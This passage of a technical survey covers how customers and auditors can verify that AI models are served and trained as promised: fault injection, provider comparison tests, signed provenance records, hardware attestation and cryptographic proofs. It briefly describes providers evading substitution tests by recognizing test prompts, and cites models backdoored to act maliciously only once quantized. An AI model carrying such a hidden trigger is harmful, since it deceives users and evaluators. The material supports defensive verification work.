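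The study ran 13 tasks and injected each fault at a random place in the model, ten times for every test question. Accuracy fell by up to 4.25% on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01% on tasks that required a written answer. The stage of inference at which the fault occurred influenced the outcome most. These figures cover only runs in which a fault occurred, not how often chips in service produce such faults, and no company appears to have published that rate.

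Repeated faults do much more damage than single ones. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) injected up to eight faults into a single run. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, GPT2-large then gave correct results in 36.4% of runs and Llama3.2-1B in 25.0%. On school mathematics problems, some models still gave correct results in about 60% of runs. Larger models were not reliably more robust.

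A wrong value can spread through the rest of a reply because the model generates each token from earlier tokens and cached intermediate results. Corruption in a server's stored copy of the weights can affect every reply until the server reloads them.

One defective chip would barely change a fleet-wide average. Suppose each of 1,000 replicas runs on one chip, and one chip is defective, in line with Meta's estimate of one in a thousand. If the defect lowers that replica's accuracy from 80% to 75%, the fleet's average accuracy falls by 0.005 percentage points. By the earlier formula, it would take 256 million questions for that drop to equal two standard errors, but only 256 if the operator tested the faulty replica alone. Testing all 1,000 replicas this way takes 256,000 questions and would also flag about 23 healthy replicas by chance, which the operator would have to retest.

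OpenAI has documented one case of silent corruption in the systems around its models. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes crashes in Rockset, a database service that ChatGPT uses to search users' documents and conversations. The crashes seemed impossible because a value that tracks a program's position in memory was off by eight bytes. The engineers at first ruled out faulty hardware because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine.

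They then had ChatGPT write a script to classify every crash file from the previous year, and the crashes fell into two groups. One group came from a single region and began on a clear date, and the engineers traced it to one physical server. The other came from an 18-year-old bug in a widely used software library. Weeks of stress tests on the bad server never reproduced the corruption, but the first group of crashes stopped when OpenAI took the server out of service. The faulty part was a CPU in a database, and the team noticed it only because programs crashed. If a GPU running a language model slightly miscalculated a token's probability, it would leave no crash file.

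### Comparing providers of the same model

Customers can't see the crash files or the hardware, so they have to rely on the replies. When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can sell access to the model, and customers can compare those companies' replies with replies from the developer's own service. In *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduces a public test that makes this comparison for its Kimi K2 models. The test concentrates on tool calls, in which the model's output triggers an action by another program, such as a search.

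According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version of the test for an open evaluation program, the software sends each provider a fixed set of prompts and compares its decisions with those of Moonshot's official service. If both call a tool on *TP* prompts, only the provider does on *FP*, and only the official service does on *FN*, their similarity is the F1 score,

*F*₁ = 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*).

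For instance, if the official service calls a tool on 1,000 prompts, the provider calls one on 900, and 800 prompts are in both groups, the score is (2 × 800)/(1,000 + 900), or 84%. The test also checks whether each call follows the required format.

In Moonshot's results for November 2025, its own service made 1,958 tool calls with the K2 Thinking model and the provider Fireworks made 1,703. All of these calls had the right format, so a format check alone would have missed the 13% difference in how often the model used its tools. The similarity score needs a generous margin because, at the test's temperature of 1.0, even a correct model may call a tool in one run and not in another. For Moonshot's own faster Turbo service, the table gives only a lower bound of 73% similarity.

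A provider can score low without cheating. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran the test on the open-source vLLM software and tried to match Moonshot's near-perfect results. Based on that work, it recommends newer versions of the model's chat template, the file that arranges messages and tool descriptions into the text the model reads. An honest provider with the right weights but an old template could therefore have failed.

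Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* extends the company's earlier tests with image questions, programming tasks, and mathematics problems whose long answers reveal cache bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss. Moonshot also offers providers early access to new models so that they can find mistakes before customers do, and plans a public leaderboard. Moonshot competes with the providers it ranks, so it helps that outsiders can rerun most of the tests, though the full programming test is not public.

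### Testing for a substituted model

A general test for substitution asks whether two sets of replies could have come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed one in *Model Equality Testing*, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. Let *x* and *x*′ be two replies from a trusted copy of the model, *y* and *y*′ two replies from the provider, and *k* a measure of how similar two replies are. Then

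MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)],

where E stands for the average. If replies from the two sources resemble each other as much as replies from the same source do, the result is zero.

Suppose the trusted model answers a question with "red" 60% of the time and "blue" 40%, while the provider's model splits 80% to 20%. If *k* is 1 for identical replies and 0 otherwise, its average is 0.52 for two trusted replies, 0.68 for two provider replies and 0.56 for one of each, so MMD² is 0.52 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. To check whether chance could produce such a value, the tester shuffles all the replies between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much.

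For longer replies, Gao and colleagues based their test on the number of positions at which two texts have the same character. With about ten replies per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across alterations such as quantization. Using it in the summer of 2024, they found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models did not match the weights Meta had published.

Asking for ten replies to the same prompt is expensive and looks unusual. The rank-based test from 2025 needs only one reply to each prompt from the provider. The tester generates many replies to the same prompt on a trusted local copy of the model, scores all the replies, and finds where the provider's reply ranks among the local ones. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so about 20 of the provider's replies to 200 prompts should rank in the lowest tenth. If another model's replies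 landed there 30% of the time, the count would be about 60, far above 20 given a standard deviation of about four.

Both tests need a trusted copy of the model, which customers cannot get for a closed model such as Claude. Customers can still check for changes over time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens tie as the most probable. At a low temperature *T*, the chance of choosing the first of two tokens is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)), where *d* is the first token's score minus the second's. With *T* = 0.05, a tie gives 50%, and increasing *d* by only 0.1 raises this to 88%. For an ordinary prompt where *d* is 3, the same increase has no visible effect, because the software already picks the first token practically every time.

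Chauvin and colleagues easily found border inputs for most endpoints they tried. Their method performed as well as the best methods that need the model's token probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of existing methods. However, it cannot show that the original model was the promised one, and it is so sensitive that it might also react to a harmless change of chip or kernel.

### When the provider recognizes the test

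These detection rates assume that the provider treats the test like any other traffic. Cai and colleagues also consider randomized substitution, in which the provider answers only a fraction *q* of requests with the cheaper model. This multiplies the discrepancy MMD² by *q*². In the "red" and "blue" example, substituting one request in ten reduces it from 0.08 to 0.0008. The rank test weakens similarly, with the expected count in the lowest tenth falling from 60 to 24, well within the normal range around 20. In general, the tester needs about 1/*q*² times as many prompts, or about 100 times as many if the provider substitutes a tenth of requests.

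A provider can evade the test at even lower cost by recognizing its prompts. If the provider recognizes a fraction *r* of the test prompts and answers them with the genuine model, only *q*(1 − *r*) of the replies the tester sees come from the substitute. When *r* reaches 1, all the test replies are genuine, and the detection rate falls to the false-alarm rate. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would then catch the cheating provider 5% of the time, whether it had previously detected substitution 77% or 99% of the time.

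How likely that is depends on the prompts. Moonshot's are public, so a provider could keep a list of them. Ten identical requests in a row, or the same border inputs every hour, would also be fairly easy to spot. The rank test is harder to evade because it never has to repeat a prompt, and its developers require prompts that look like ordinary traffic. A customer could also apply it to real requests after the replies have arrived, when the provider can no longer change them. The customer would need the exact prompts and settings, a trusted copy of the model, and enough requests to make up for any that the provider answered honestly.

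## Signed records and hardware attestation

Signed records, unlike a customer's test questions, don't have to be kept secret from the provider. They can link a served model to a particular checkpoint and set of training data. Hardware attestation adds evidence from the chip of which software is running.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3, so changing one letter changes the whole fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Two people can therefore check that they have the same file by comparing hashes, without sending each other the file.

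A digital signature shows who vouches for a file. The signer creates two related keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The signer then uses the private key to turn the file's hash into a signature, which anyone can check with the public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the file's contents are true.

A Merkle tree can represent a large training set with a single hash. Each document is hashed, the hashes are combined and hashed in pairs, and the pairing repeats until one hash, the root, remains. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) gives a sample record for 15 million documents. To prove that one document is among them, the trainer needs to reveal at most 24 other hashes (768 bytes), because 24 rounds of pairing can cover 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, documents. This doesn't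 disclose any of the other documents. The tree gives no equally short proof that a document is absent.

### From dataset to answer

Sharif proposes a chain of signed records, each containing the hash of the previous one. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. It expired on October 2, 2026, and is not an internet standard. Its record for the finished weights has no field for the hash of the training code, so the chain below adds a record of the training run.

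| Record | Main contents | What may be untrue despite a valid signature |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset manifest | Merkle root of the documents | The trainer used only these documents |
| Training run | Hashes of the code and settings | This code ran |
| Checkpoint | Hash of the weights | The weights came from this run |
| Conversion | Hashes of the old weights, new weights and conversion program | The new weights came from the old ones |
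| Deployment | Hash of the served weights, and a public key for checking answers | The server loaded these weights |
| Answer | Hashes of the prompt and reply | The served model wrote this reply |

A training run usually has several inputs, such as data, code and an earlier checkpoint. *Atlas* (2025) puts the hash of each verified input's record into the output's signed record, so a verifier can trace a model's history through all of these inputs.

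If a trainer signs the manifest only after someone complains about the data, it can leave out the embarrassing documents. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends adding the dataset's hash to an append-only log before training begins. Anyone watching the log would notice if the trainer later changed or removed the entry. But every signature would still be valid if the trainer omitted documents from the manifest at the start and trained on them anyway.

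### Why quantization breaks the chain

A hash can show that two files differ but not by how much. Suppose quantization rounds a checkpoint's weight of 0.7312 to the nearest 0.01 and stores it as the whole number 73. The model may behave almost exactly as before, but the new file's hash has no visible relation to the old one. An outsider who compares the hashes sees a mismatch whether the provider quantized the promised model or installed a different one. Merging the pieces of a checkpoint from different ranks or rearranging the weights for the serving software causes the same problem.

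The conversion therefore needs its own signed record. Sharif's version lists the hashes of the original weights, the quantized weights and the conversion program, along with the largest error and the mean squared error for each layer. An auditor without access to the weights has to trust the signer, but one with both sets can recalculate those errors. If the conversion is deterministic, that auditor can also repeat it and should get the same hash for the quantized weights.

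A valid signature doesn't guarantee that the figures in a record are possible. Sharif's sample record lists a largest error of 0.0012 and a mean squared error of 0.00003 for one layer. These can't both be right, because the mean squared error can't exceed the square of the largest error, which is 0.00000144.

Faithful conversion can also change how a model behaves. Sharif cites research in which attackers made models that seemed harmless at full precision but behaved maliciously once quantized, with a success rate of 88.7%. If ordinary rounding alone triggers the behavior, the errors in the conversion record will look normal. Safety tests therefore have to cover the quantized model that users will receive, regardless of its recorded origin.

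### Signing tools and standards in 2026

The best-supported tool for signing weights comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the tool hashes every file in a model and lists the files and hashes in a manifest, which the developer signs. OpenSSF says signing is particularly important because the team that trains a large model is often not the team that deploys it.

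*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of Model Signing in April 2025. OpenSSF published a specification for the format that June and credits contributors from Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies (OpenSSF, 2025). According to Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its public catalog since March 2025. But as of May 2026, the latest release of the software was Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), which its developers label as alpha.

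*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes several other standards for recording how people made software or what it contains. SLSA provenance records the system that built a file, along with its settings and dependencies, so it could supply the missing record of the training run. The in-toto framework covers signed claims about individual steps. CycloneDX and SPDX provide inventories of models, datasets and software. One inventory tool marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved, which helps an auditor separate what a developer stated from what the tool found. None of these records proves that a system is safe or meets its requirements.

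According to Sharif, no production system as of March 2026 signed each answer in a way that tied it to a model version and its training data. Even with signed answers, a provider that controlled the signing key could generate a reply with a small model, attach a large model's hash and sign both. Preventing this substitution requires keeping the key where the provider can't use it freely.

### Attestation, step by step

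Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, describes how AMD's server CPUs do this:

1. AMD fuses a unique secret into each chip. The chip combines it with the version numbers of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, to create a signing key. Rolling back the firmware changes the key, which exposes the old version.
2. As the machine starts, a security processor hashes the firmware, the core of the operating system and the startup files. Engineers call these hashes measurements. The startup files contain the hash of the rest of the operating system, which in turn checks the application.
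3. A user's device sends a random number. The server creates a new pair of keys for the connection, and the chip signs a report that covers the measurements, the firmware version, the new public key and the random number.
4. The device follows AMD's certificates from the chip's key to a root key it already trusts. It then compares the report with published values and connects only if everything matches.

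The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old report. The public key ties the report to the connection, so the device can verify that its data will go to the machine that produced the report.

The measurements identify the software but do not show that it works correctly, so someone still has to inspect the hashed code. If AMD's chip had measured the software library that damaged BLOOM's training, the attestation report would still have been valid.

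### Protected environments on CPUs and GPUs

An operator who can read or alter a running program could bypass all these checks after startup. A trusted execution environment is a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from the operator's other software. On AMD and Intel server CPUs, it is usually a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts with keys that the operator's software never receives.

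A language model also needs a protected GPU. In Meta's system, the virtual machine requests a signed report from the GPU and compares it with reference values from Nvidia. If they don't match, the virtual machine shuts down. Otherwise, it sets up an encrypted connection with the GPU. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs don't encrypt their memory or the NVLink connections between GPUs. Meta considers both difficult to tap because of their high speed and the way Nvidia packages the memory. The newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic.

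Extending the environment across a training cluster is harder. In the 1,024-rank job described earlier, a verifier would need reports from all 1,024 GPUs, their CPUs and any switch that could alter their traffic, because one unchecked GPU could send a false gradient to every copy of the model. Whenever the operator replaced a failed node, the verifier would have to check the new one.

The nodes also have to exchange data quickly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that GPUs normally send data straight to the network card, but protection blocks this shortcut, so the data has to pass through the CPU at both ends. In the paper's tests, protection cut the CPU-to-GPU speed from 51.6 GB per second to between 3.5 and about 10. At 10 GB per second, moving 10 GB of gradients across that link would take 1 second instead of 0.2.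 A standard called TDISP could bring the network card into the protected environment, but the tested platform did not yet have the hardware and driver support.

Nvidia describes its Rubin platform as the first to offer a trusted execution environment for a whole rack. In an abstract for the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), the company called attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system a challenge, and said it would present a method for several nodes.

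### What protection costs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs with and without protection on a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel CPUs. They work for a company that sells confidential computing, and they measured only performance, not security.

| Job | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| Serving on one GPU, unmodified software | 34–39% lower throughput |
| Serving on one GPU, patched software | Usually under 1% lower |
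| Serving on four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% lower |
| Serving on eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% lower |
| The same eight GPUs with short answers | About 14% lower |
| Training on eight GPUs | 11–13% more time per step |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | 24% more time per step |

Protection barely slows calculations on the GPU. Much of the slowdown comes from sending commands to it. Starting a kernel takes 15.7 microseconds with protection, up from 3.45 without it. In one vLLM test, generating a token for each of eight requests took about 185 kernel launches, so the longer launches would add 2.27 milliseconds. The measured time rose by almost the same amount, from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Sending many commands as one bundle removes most of the delay.

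Unpatched software can also leave the GPU idle while it waits for each new token to reach the CPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work on Hopper that likewise identified transfers between CPU and GPU as an important source of overhead.

Bundling commands does not reduce the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs. Training exchanges a lot of data between GPUs, so it slows down more than well-configured serving does. The 11–13% slowdown applies to a single server and does not include the slower route between nodes. Even at that rate, a 60-day run would take about a week longer.

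Confidential computing mode also makes it harder to find slow machines. Nvidia's GPUs disable kernel profiling and some timers in this mode because precise timings could reveal secrets. An operator can still time work from the CPU, but a straggler analysis that needs the duration of each GPU operation would have much less data.

### Phones that reject unpublished software

Apple uses attestation to protect the privacy of requests that are too demanding for an iPhone to process. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a public, append-only log that contains the measurements of every software release for its AI servers. The phone encrypts a request only for servers whose measurements match a release in the log. If Apple wrote a version that secretly saved users' prompts, it would have to add that version to the log before phones would send it anything it could decrypt. The entry would be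 permanent, and researchers could inspect the software once Apple published it, which Apple allows itself up to 90 days to do after logging it.

Apple originally ran Private Cloud Compute only on its own chips in its own datacenters. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (Apple, June 2026) describes extending it to Google Cloud with Nvidia GPUs and Intel CPUs. Apple requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised. It also keeps an append-only ledger of the machines. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the extension was still in preview and that Apple's own servers would keep running alongside it.

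Meta's Private Processing service lets WhatsApp users summarize messages with a language model without showing the messages to Meta. The WhatsApp app contains AMD's root key and the minimum firmware version number it accepts. It also checks that Cloudflare, an outside company, has logged the server's software, and refuses to connect if any check fails.

Meta also logs the hashes of its model weights and system prompts, but keeps the files private. Outside researchers can check that a server has loaded the logged weights, but can't test the weights to find out which model they belong to. In Google's comparable service, the user's device directly checks only the first server. Google checks the servers behind it against internal reference values, so users have to rely on Google for those values.

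These designs also depend on details that are easy to get wrong. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems found in Meta's service before launch, eight of them severe. Some files could change the program's behavior but were not part of the measurement, so an insider could have altered them without invalidating the report. The service also relied on the firmware's self-reported version, and its reports did not include a fresh random number. Meta fixed 16 problems completely and four partly, and deliberately left eight minor ones unfixed.

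### Attacks by someone who can open the server

In late 2025, researchers published Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three attacks on trusted execution environments. All three require physical access to the server, because the attacker must place a device between the CPU and its memory.

According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), two earlier attacks affected Intel systems with older DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended the work to current DDR5 systems. The researchers also broke the protection of AMD's confidential virtual machines. They could extract secret keys, which defeats the guarantee that the operator can't read data inside the protected environment. SecurityWeek quotes them as saying they also broke Nvidia's GPU attestation, because it relies on the CPU's environment. A validly signed attestation report might therefore not prove that the published software is running.

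Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD planned no fix and that there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. The researchers recommended software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive.

These attacks may be a tolerable risk for a company that rents machines from a well-guarded datacenter and mainly fears hackers. They matter far more if the company suspects the datacenter's owner, who can open any server. Meta logs the identities of the CPUs it has authorized, so a key taken from another AMD chip would not be enough, but Meta also controls the authorized machines.

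Apple's original design included defenses against attackers with physical access. Apple photographs server components in high resolution during manufacturing, seals each server with a tamper switch, and checks it again in the datacenter with an outside observer present. It also hides users' identities from the systems that route requests, so someone who compromises one server cannot direct a chosen person's requests to it. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) contains a report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, which examined the company's controls over preparing these servers from May 2025 to April 2026. This part of the evidence comes from people who inspected procedures rather than from a chip. A verifier who trusts neither the chip nor the people around it needs proofs that don't require trusted hardware.

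### A defective GPU with a valid report

Suppose a protected server contains the GPU from earlier that returns 40 when it multiplies 4 by 8. The attestation is still correct despite the wrong answer, because the GPU is genuine, its firmware matches Nvidia's reference values, the server runs exactly the published program and every signature is valid. The encrypted connection to another chip would reveal any change to the result in transit, but it would not reveal this error, because the GPU produced 40 before encryption began.

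If this happens during training, the damaged checkpoint still gets a valid hash and signature. Customers can then confirm that they received the weights the developer signed, but those weights are damaged. Nvidia lists self-testing on its Rubin platform separately from confidential computing, which makes sense because the two address different problems.

Attestation can still help with silent data corruption. If the attested program includes AEGIS-style checksums, the attestation report shows that the operator did not remove them, although the checksums would still miss the same faults. Valid attestation also makes altered software a less likely explanation for a wrong result. If the training records include the identity of each GPU, an operator who later finds a defective one can trace which checkpoints it helped to produce and which served models came from them.

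## Proving that a computation was carried out

A verifier who trusts neither the chips nor the people who run them can repeat the whole computation and compare the results. For a large training run, that would take a second cluster and weeks or months. The verifier therefore wants a check that takes far less computation than the original but that a dishonest prover would probably fail.

Researchers have developed four main ways to prove that a computation was carried out. The verifier can repeat a random sample of the work, let two provers challenge each other's results, ask for a mathematical proof, or test a trainer's log of the run.

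### Random rechecking

If a fraction *f* of a provider's answers are false, a verifier who rechecks *n* of them at random will find at least one false answer with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 1% of answers are false, 300 random rechecks will catch at least one false answer with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This holds whether the provider has given ten thousand answers or ten billion. If only 0.1% are false, the verifier needs about 3,000 rechecks for the same chance of catching one. A single false answer among a million would escape 300 rechecks 99.97% of the time.

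The verifier has to choose the sample after the provider has given its answers. Otherwise the provider could do honest work only on the answers it knows will be checked. The recheck also has to distinguish false answers from honest ones reliably. If it detects only half of the false answers, the verifier needs about 600 rechecks instead of 300. If it wrongly rejects 1% of honest answers, 300 rechecks will produce about three false alarms.

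Rechecking a model's reply is faster than generating it, because the model generates tokens one at a time, while a verifier who already has the whole reply can run all its tokens through the model at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the throughput of this step, called prefill, at three to five times that of generation.

### Fingerprints that survive rounding

Rounding differences between healthy servers usually rule out an exact comparison of their results. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares only the largest activations in the model's last layer. Rounding barely affects these, but it can completely change a small activation, which is often the difference between two nearly equal numbers.

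For every 32 new tokens, the provider saves the 128 largest values. To avoid storing their positions, it finds a polynomial that gives the right value at each of the 128 positions. For example, the value 10 at position 3 and the value 16 at position 5 both lie on *y* = 3*x* + 1, so the provider can store just 3 and 1. The verifier reruns the model, finds the positions of its own largest values and uses the polynomial to recover the provider's values at those positions. The 128 coefficients and one extra number take 258 bytes.

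The verifier then compares the exponents, which give each number's rough size. In the tests, at most 28 of the 128 exponents differed between honest servers with different GPUs and attention software. At least 125 differed when the model was substituted, and at least 67 when the model was correct but the prompt had been secretly altered. TOPLOC's limit was 38, so it caught every substitution and altered prompt and raised no false alarms. Ong and colleagues chose the limit after seeing some of these results, but this hardly matters, because any limit from 29 to 66 would have given the same results.

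Quantization is harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference. A provider can also generate the reply with a cheaper model and then run the text through the promised model once to produce valid fingerprints, because the fingerprints show only that the promised model processed the reply, not that it generated it.

### Rechecking the choice of tokens

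Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, closes this gap by checking how the provider chose each token. Many serving programs add a random number to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total. A random seed determines these numbers, so a verifier with the same seed can repeat the choice.

Suppose "red" scores 2.0 and "blue" 1.5, and the seed gives them random numbers of 0.1 and 0.9. Adding these gives totals of 2.1 and 2.4, so the server should pick "blue". If rounding gives the verifier scores of 2.01 and 1.49, its totals are 2.11 and 2.39, and it also picks "blue". If the server returned "red" instead, the verifier would record a discrepancy of 2.39 − 2.11 = 0.28. Honest servers seldom produce a discrepancy that large, because rounding usually changes the choice only when two totals nearly tie. In most of the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

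A single token provides little evidence, so the verifier averages the discrepancies over many tokens. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each figure is the probability that a batch of tokens from the altered server has a higher average discrepancy than a batch from an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Tokens in the batch | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache of earlier results | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
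|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.702 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because they include settings that would raise many false alarms. If the verifier tolerates at most 1% false alarms, the score for the 8-bit cache at 300 tokens falls from 0.922 to 0.587, and the method needs several thousand tokens to detect the cache reliably. The temperature change stayed undetectable at that false-alarm rate, because the honest servers used two different types of GPU. A verifier with the same hardware as the provider could detect the temperature change within a few thousand tokens.

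Activation-DiFR, a second method in the paper, compares compressed versions of the model's internal values. It scored 0.9997 on 4-bit weights using only two tokens and needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. However, like TOPLOC, it does not check who wrote the text.

All these methods require the model's weights and the full prompt, so customers of a closed model cannot use them. Token-DiFR also requires the seed and the provider's sampling code, except at temperature zero, where the server always picks the most probable token. Karvonen and colleagues used temperature zero to test five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. The output of one that advertised 8-bit weights looked like that of an 8-bit server. Two others differed more from the reference, probably in large part because they used an old chat template. A dishonest provider could pass this test by using the genuine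 model only for temperature-zero requests.

### Two provers and a referee

A client who can't recheck the work can give the same job to two provers. If their results match, the client accepts them. Otherwise, a referee has to find out which prover is wrong without repeating the job. In 2013, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described a way to do this using bisection.

Suppose the provers agree on the starting weights but disagree after a million training steps. The referee asks both for a hash of their weights after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the results diverged in the second half. Otherwise, they diverged in the first. Each further question halves the range. Because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, about 20 rounds narrow the disagreement to a single step, which both provers started with the same weights but finished with different ones.

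*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this to neural networks. Each prover sends up to about 100 hashes per round instead of bisecting, so a dispute over a million steps can narrow to 10,000, then to 100, then to one. The provers save only the first set of checkpoints during training and rerun the disputed stretch to produce the finer ones. For a model with eight billion weights, using 100 checkpoints per round means repeating about 1% of the training but storing several terabytes. Using 20 means repeating just over 5% but storing only a few hundred gigabytes.

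The referee then narrows the disputed step to one operation. Each prover sends hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in the step. At the first mismatch, the referee checks that the provers used the right operation and inputs. If only their outputs differ, the referee repeats that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

Verde depends on reproducible arithmetic. If two honest provers used different types of GPU, rounding could make their hashes differ at the first step, and the referee might rule against an honest prover. Verde's software library, RepOps, therefore fixes the order of every addition. With RepOps, training a Llama model with one billion weights on an A100 GPU took 67% longer. Inference with an eight-billion-weight model took about twice as long. RepOps worked only on single GPUs with 32-bit numbers, so it could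 not yet support the clusters and 16-bit formats that companies use to train large models.

*TAO* (2025) avoids this overhead by giving each operation its own error tolerance. Once the provers have narrowed their dispute to one operation, the referee checks that operation's result against a theoretical limit on rounding error. If the limit is too loose to be useful, a committee votes instead, and the outcome depends on the committee's honesty.

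Verde also needs at least one honest prover. If both provers return the same false result, no dispute arises, and if they return different false results, the referee rejects one and accepts the other. Two provers who rent machines in the same datacenter may also share a fault, such as a bad software update, and return the same false result. But a defective chip in only one prover's cluster would cause a dispute, which Verde would trace to the operation that went wrong.

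The client has to pay for at least two complete runs, slowed down by the software that makes them reproducible. This may be acceptable for a fine-tuning job, but few companies would pay for a second cluster to repeat their largest training run, or give an outsider the data to do it.

### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

A mathematical proof removes the need for a second prover. Freivalds published one of the simplest checks of this kind in 1977. To check a claimed product *Y* = *WX*, the verifier chooses a random vector *r* and tests whether

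*Yr* = *W*(*Xr*).

In the earlier checksum example, a faulty GPU multiplied [[1, 2], [3, 4]] by [[5, 6], [7, 8]] and returned [[19, 22], [43, 58]], with 58 in place of 50. With *r* = (2, 3), *Xr* is (28, 38), so *W*(*Xr*) is (104, 236). The claimed product gives *Yr* = (104, 260), which exposes the error.

For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the check needs three matrix-vector products, or about 0.07% of the multiplications in the full product. It can miss an error for some choices of *r*, such as *r* = (2, 0), which would multiply the wrong entry by zero. If the verifier picks each entry of *r* from *p* equally likely values in suitable arithmetic, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/*p*. The prover must not know *r* in advance, or it could choose errors that cancel.

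The check also requires the matrices themselves. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, point out that a verifier cannot apply it to secret weights from a commitment alone. (A commitment is a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them.)

### What a zero-knowledge proof adds

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check the whole calculation without seeing the weights. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, runs an integer version of the model and commits to the intermediate results. It then proves that all these numbers satisfy the model's equations.

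For matrix products, most systems use a method called sumcheck. It uses several rounds of random challenges to reduce a claim about a table of numbers to a claim about one value, much as Freivalds' check reduces a matrix to a vector. For functions such as exponentials, the provider proves that each input and its output appear together in a public table. The provider usually derives the challenges by hashing its commitments, so it can produce the proof on its own and anyone can check it later.

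Hiding a model's weights takes extra work. The main proof in *Sable* (2026), for example, is not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs about the same closed weights would leak them. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

### The cost of a proof

Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM was an early system for models of this size. In 2024, it took 803 seconds to produce a proof for Llama-2-13B. According to *TensorCommitments* (2026), checking that proof took 3.95 seconds. For Llama-2-7B, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to produce a 183 kB proof and 2.36 seconds to check it.

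zkLLM could apparently prove a reply of 2,000 tokens in minutes. Ong and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both write that it would need weeks, because they treat its published time of 803 seconds as the time for a single token, which appears to be a mistake. Sable reports that zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per weight and token, so 803 seconds would cover about 2,000 tokens. A rerun in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) with an input of 2,048 tokens supports this reading. Its measurements imply about 25 minutes for a 32-layer model.

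Proofs have become much cheaper since then:

| System | Model | Proving time per weight and token | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-13B | 30.2 picoseconds | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.48–0.75 picoseconds | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | A mixture-of-experts model | 0.56 picoseconds, counting only active weights | Yes |

A proof for 2,048 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights takes 31 to 49 seconds at *Sable*'s rate and would take about 33 minutes at zkLLM's. Newer hardware accounts for some of the difference.

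Proving still takes much longer than serving. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) calls FlashProve the most efficient system known and puts its proving time at 71–93 times the prefill time of a fast server. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* found proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token across published systems. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes such systems as early-stage infrastructure, not a replacement for ordinary serving.

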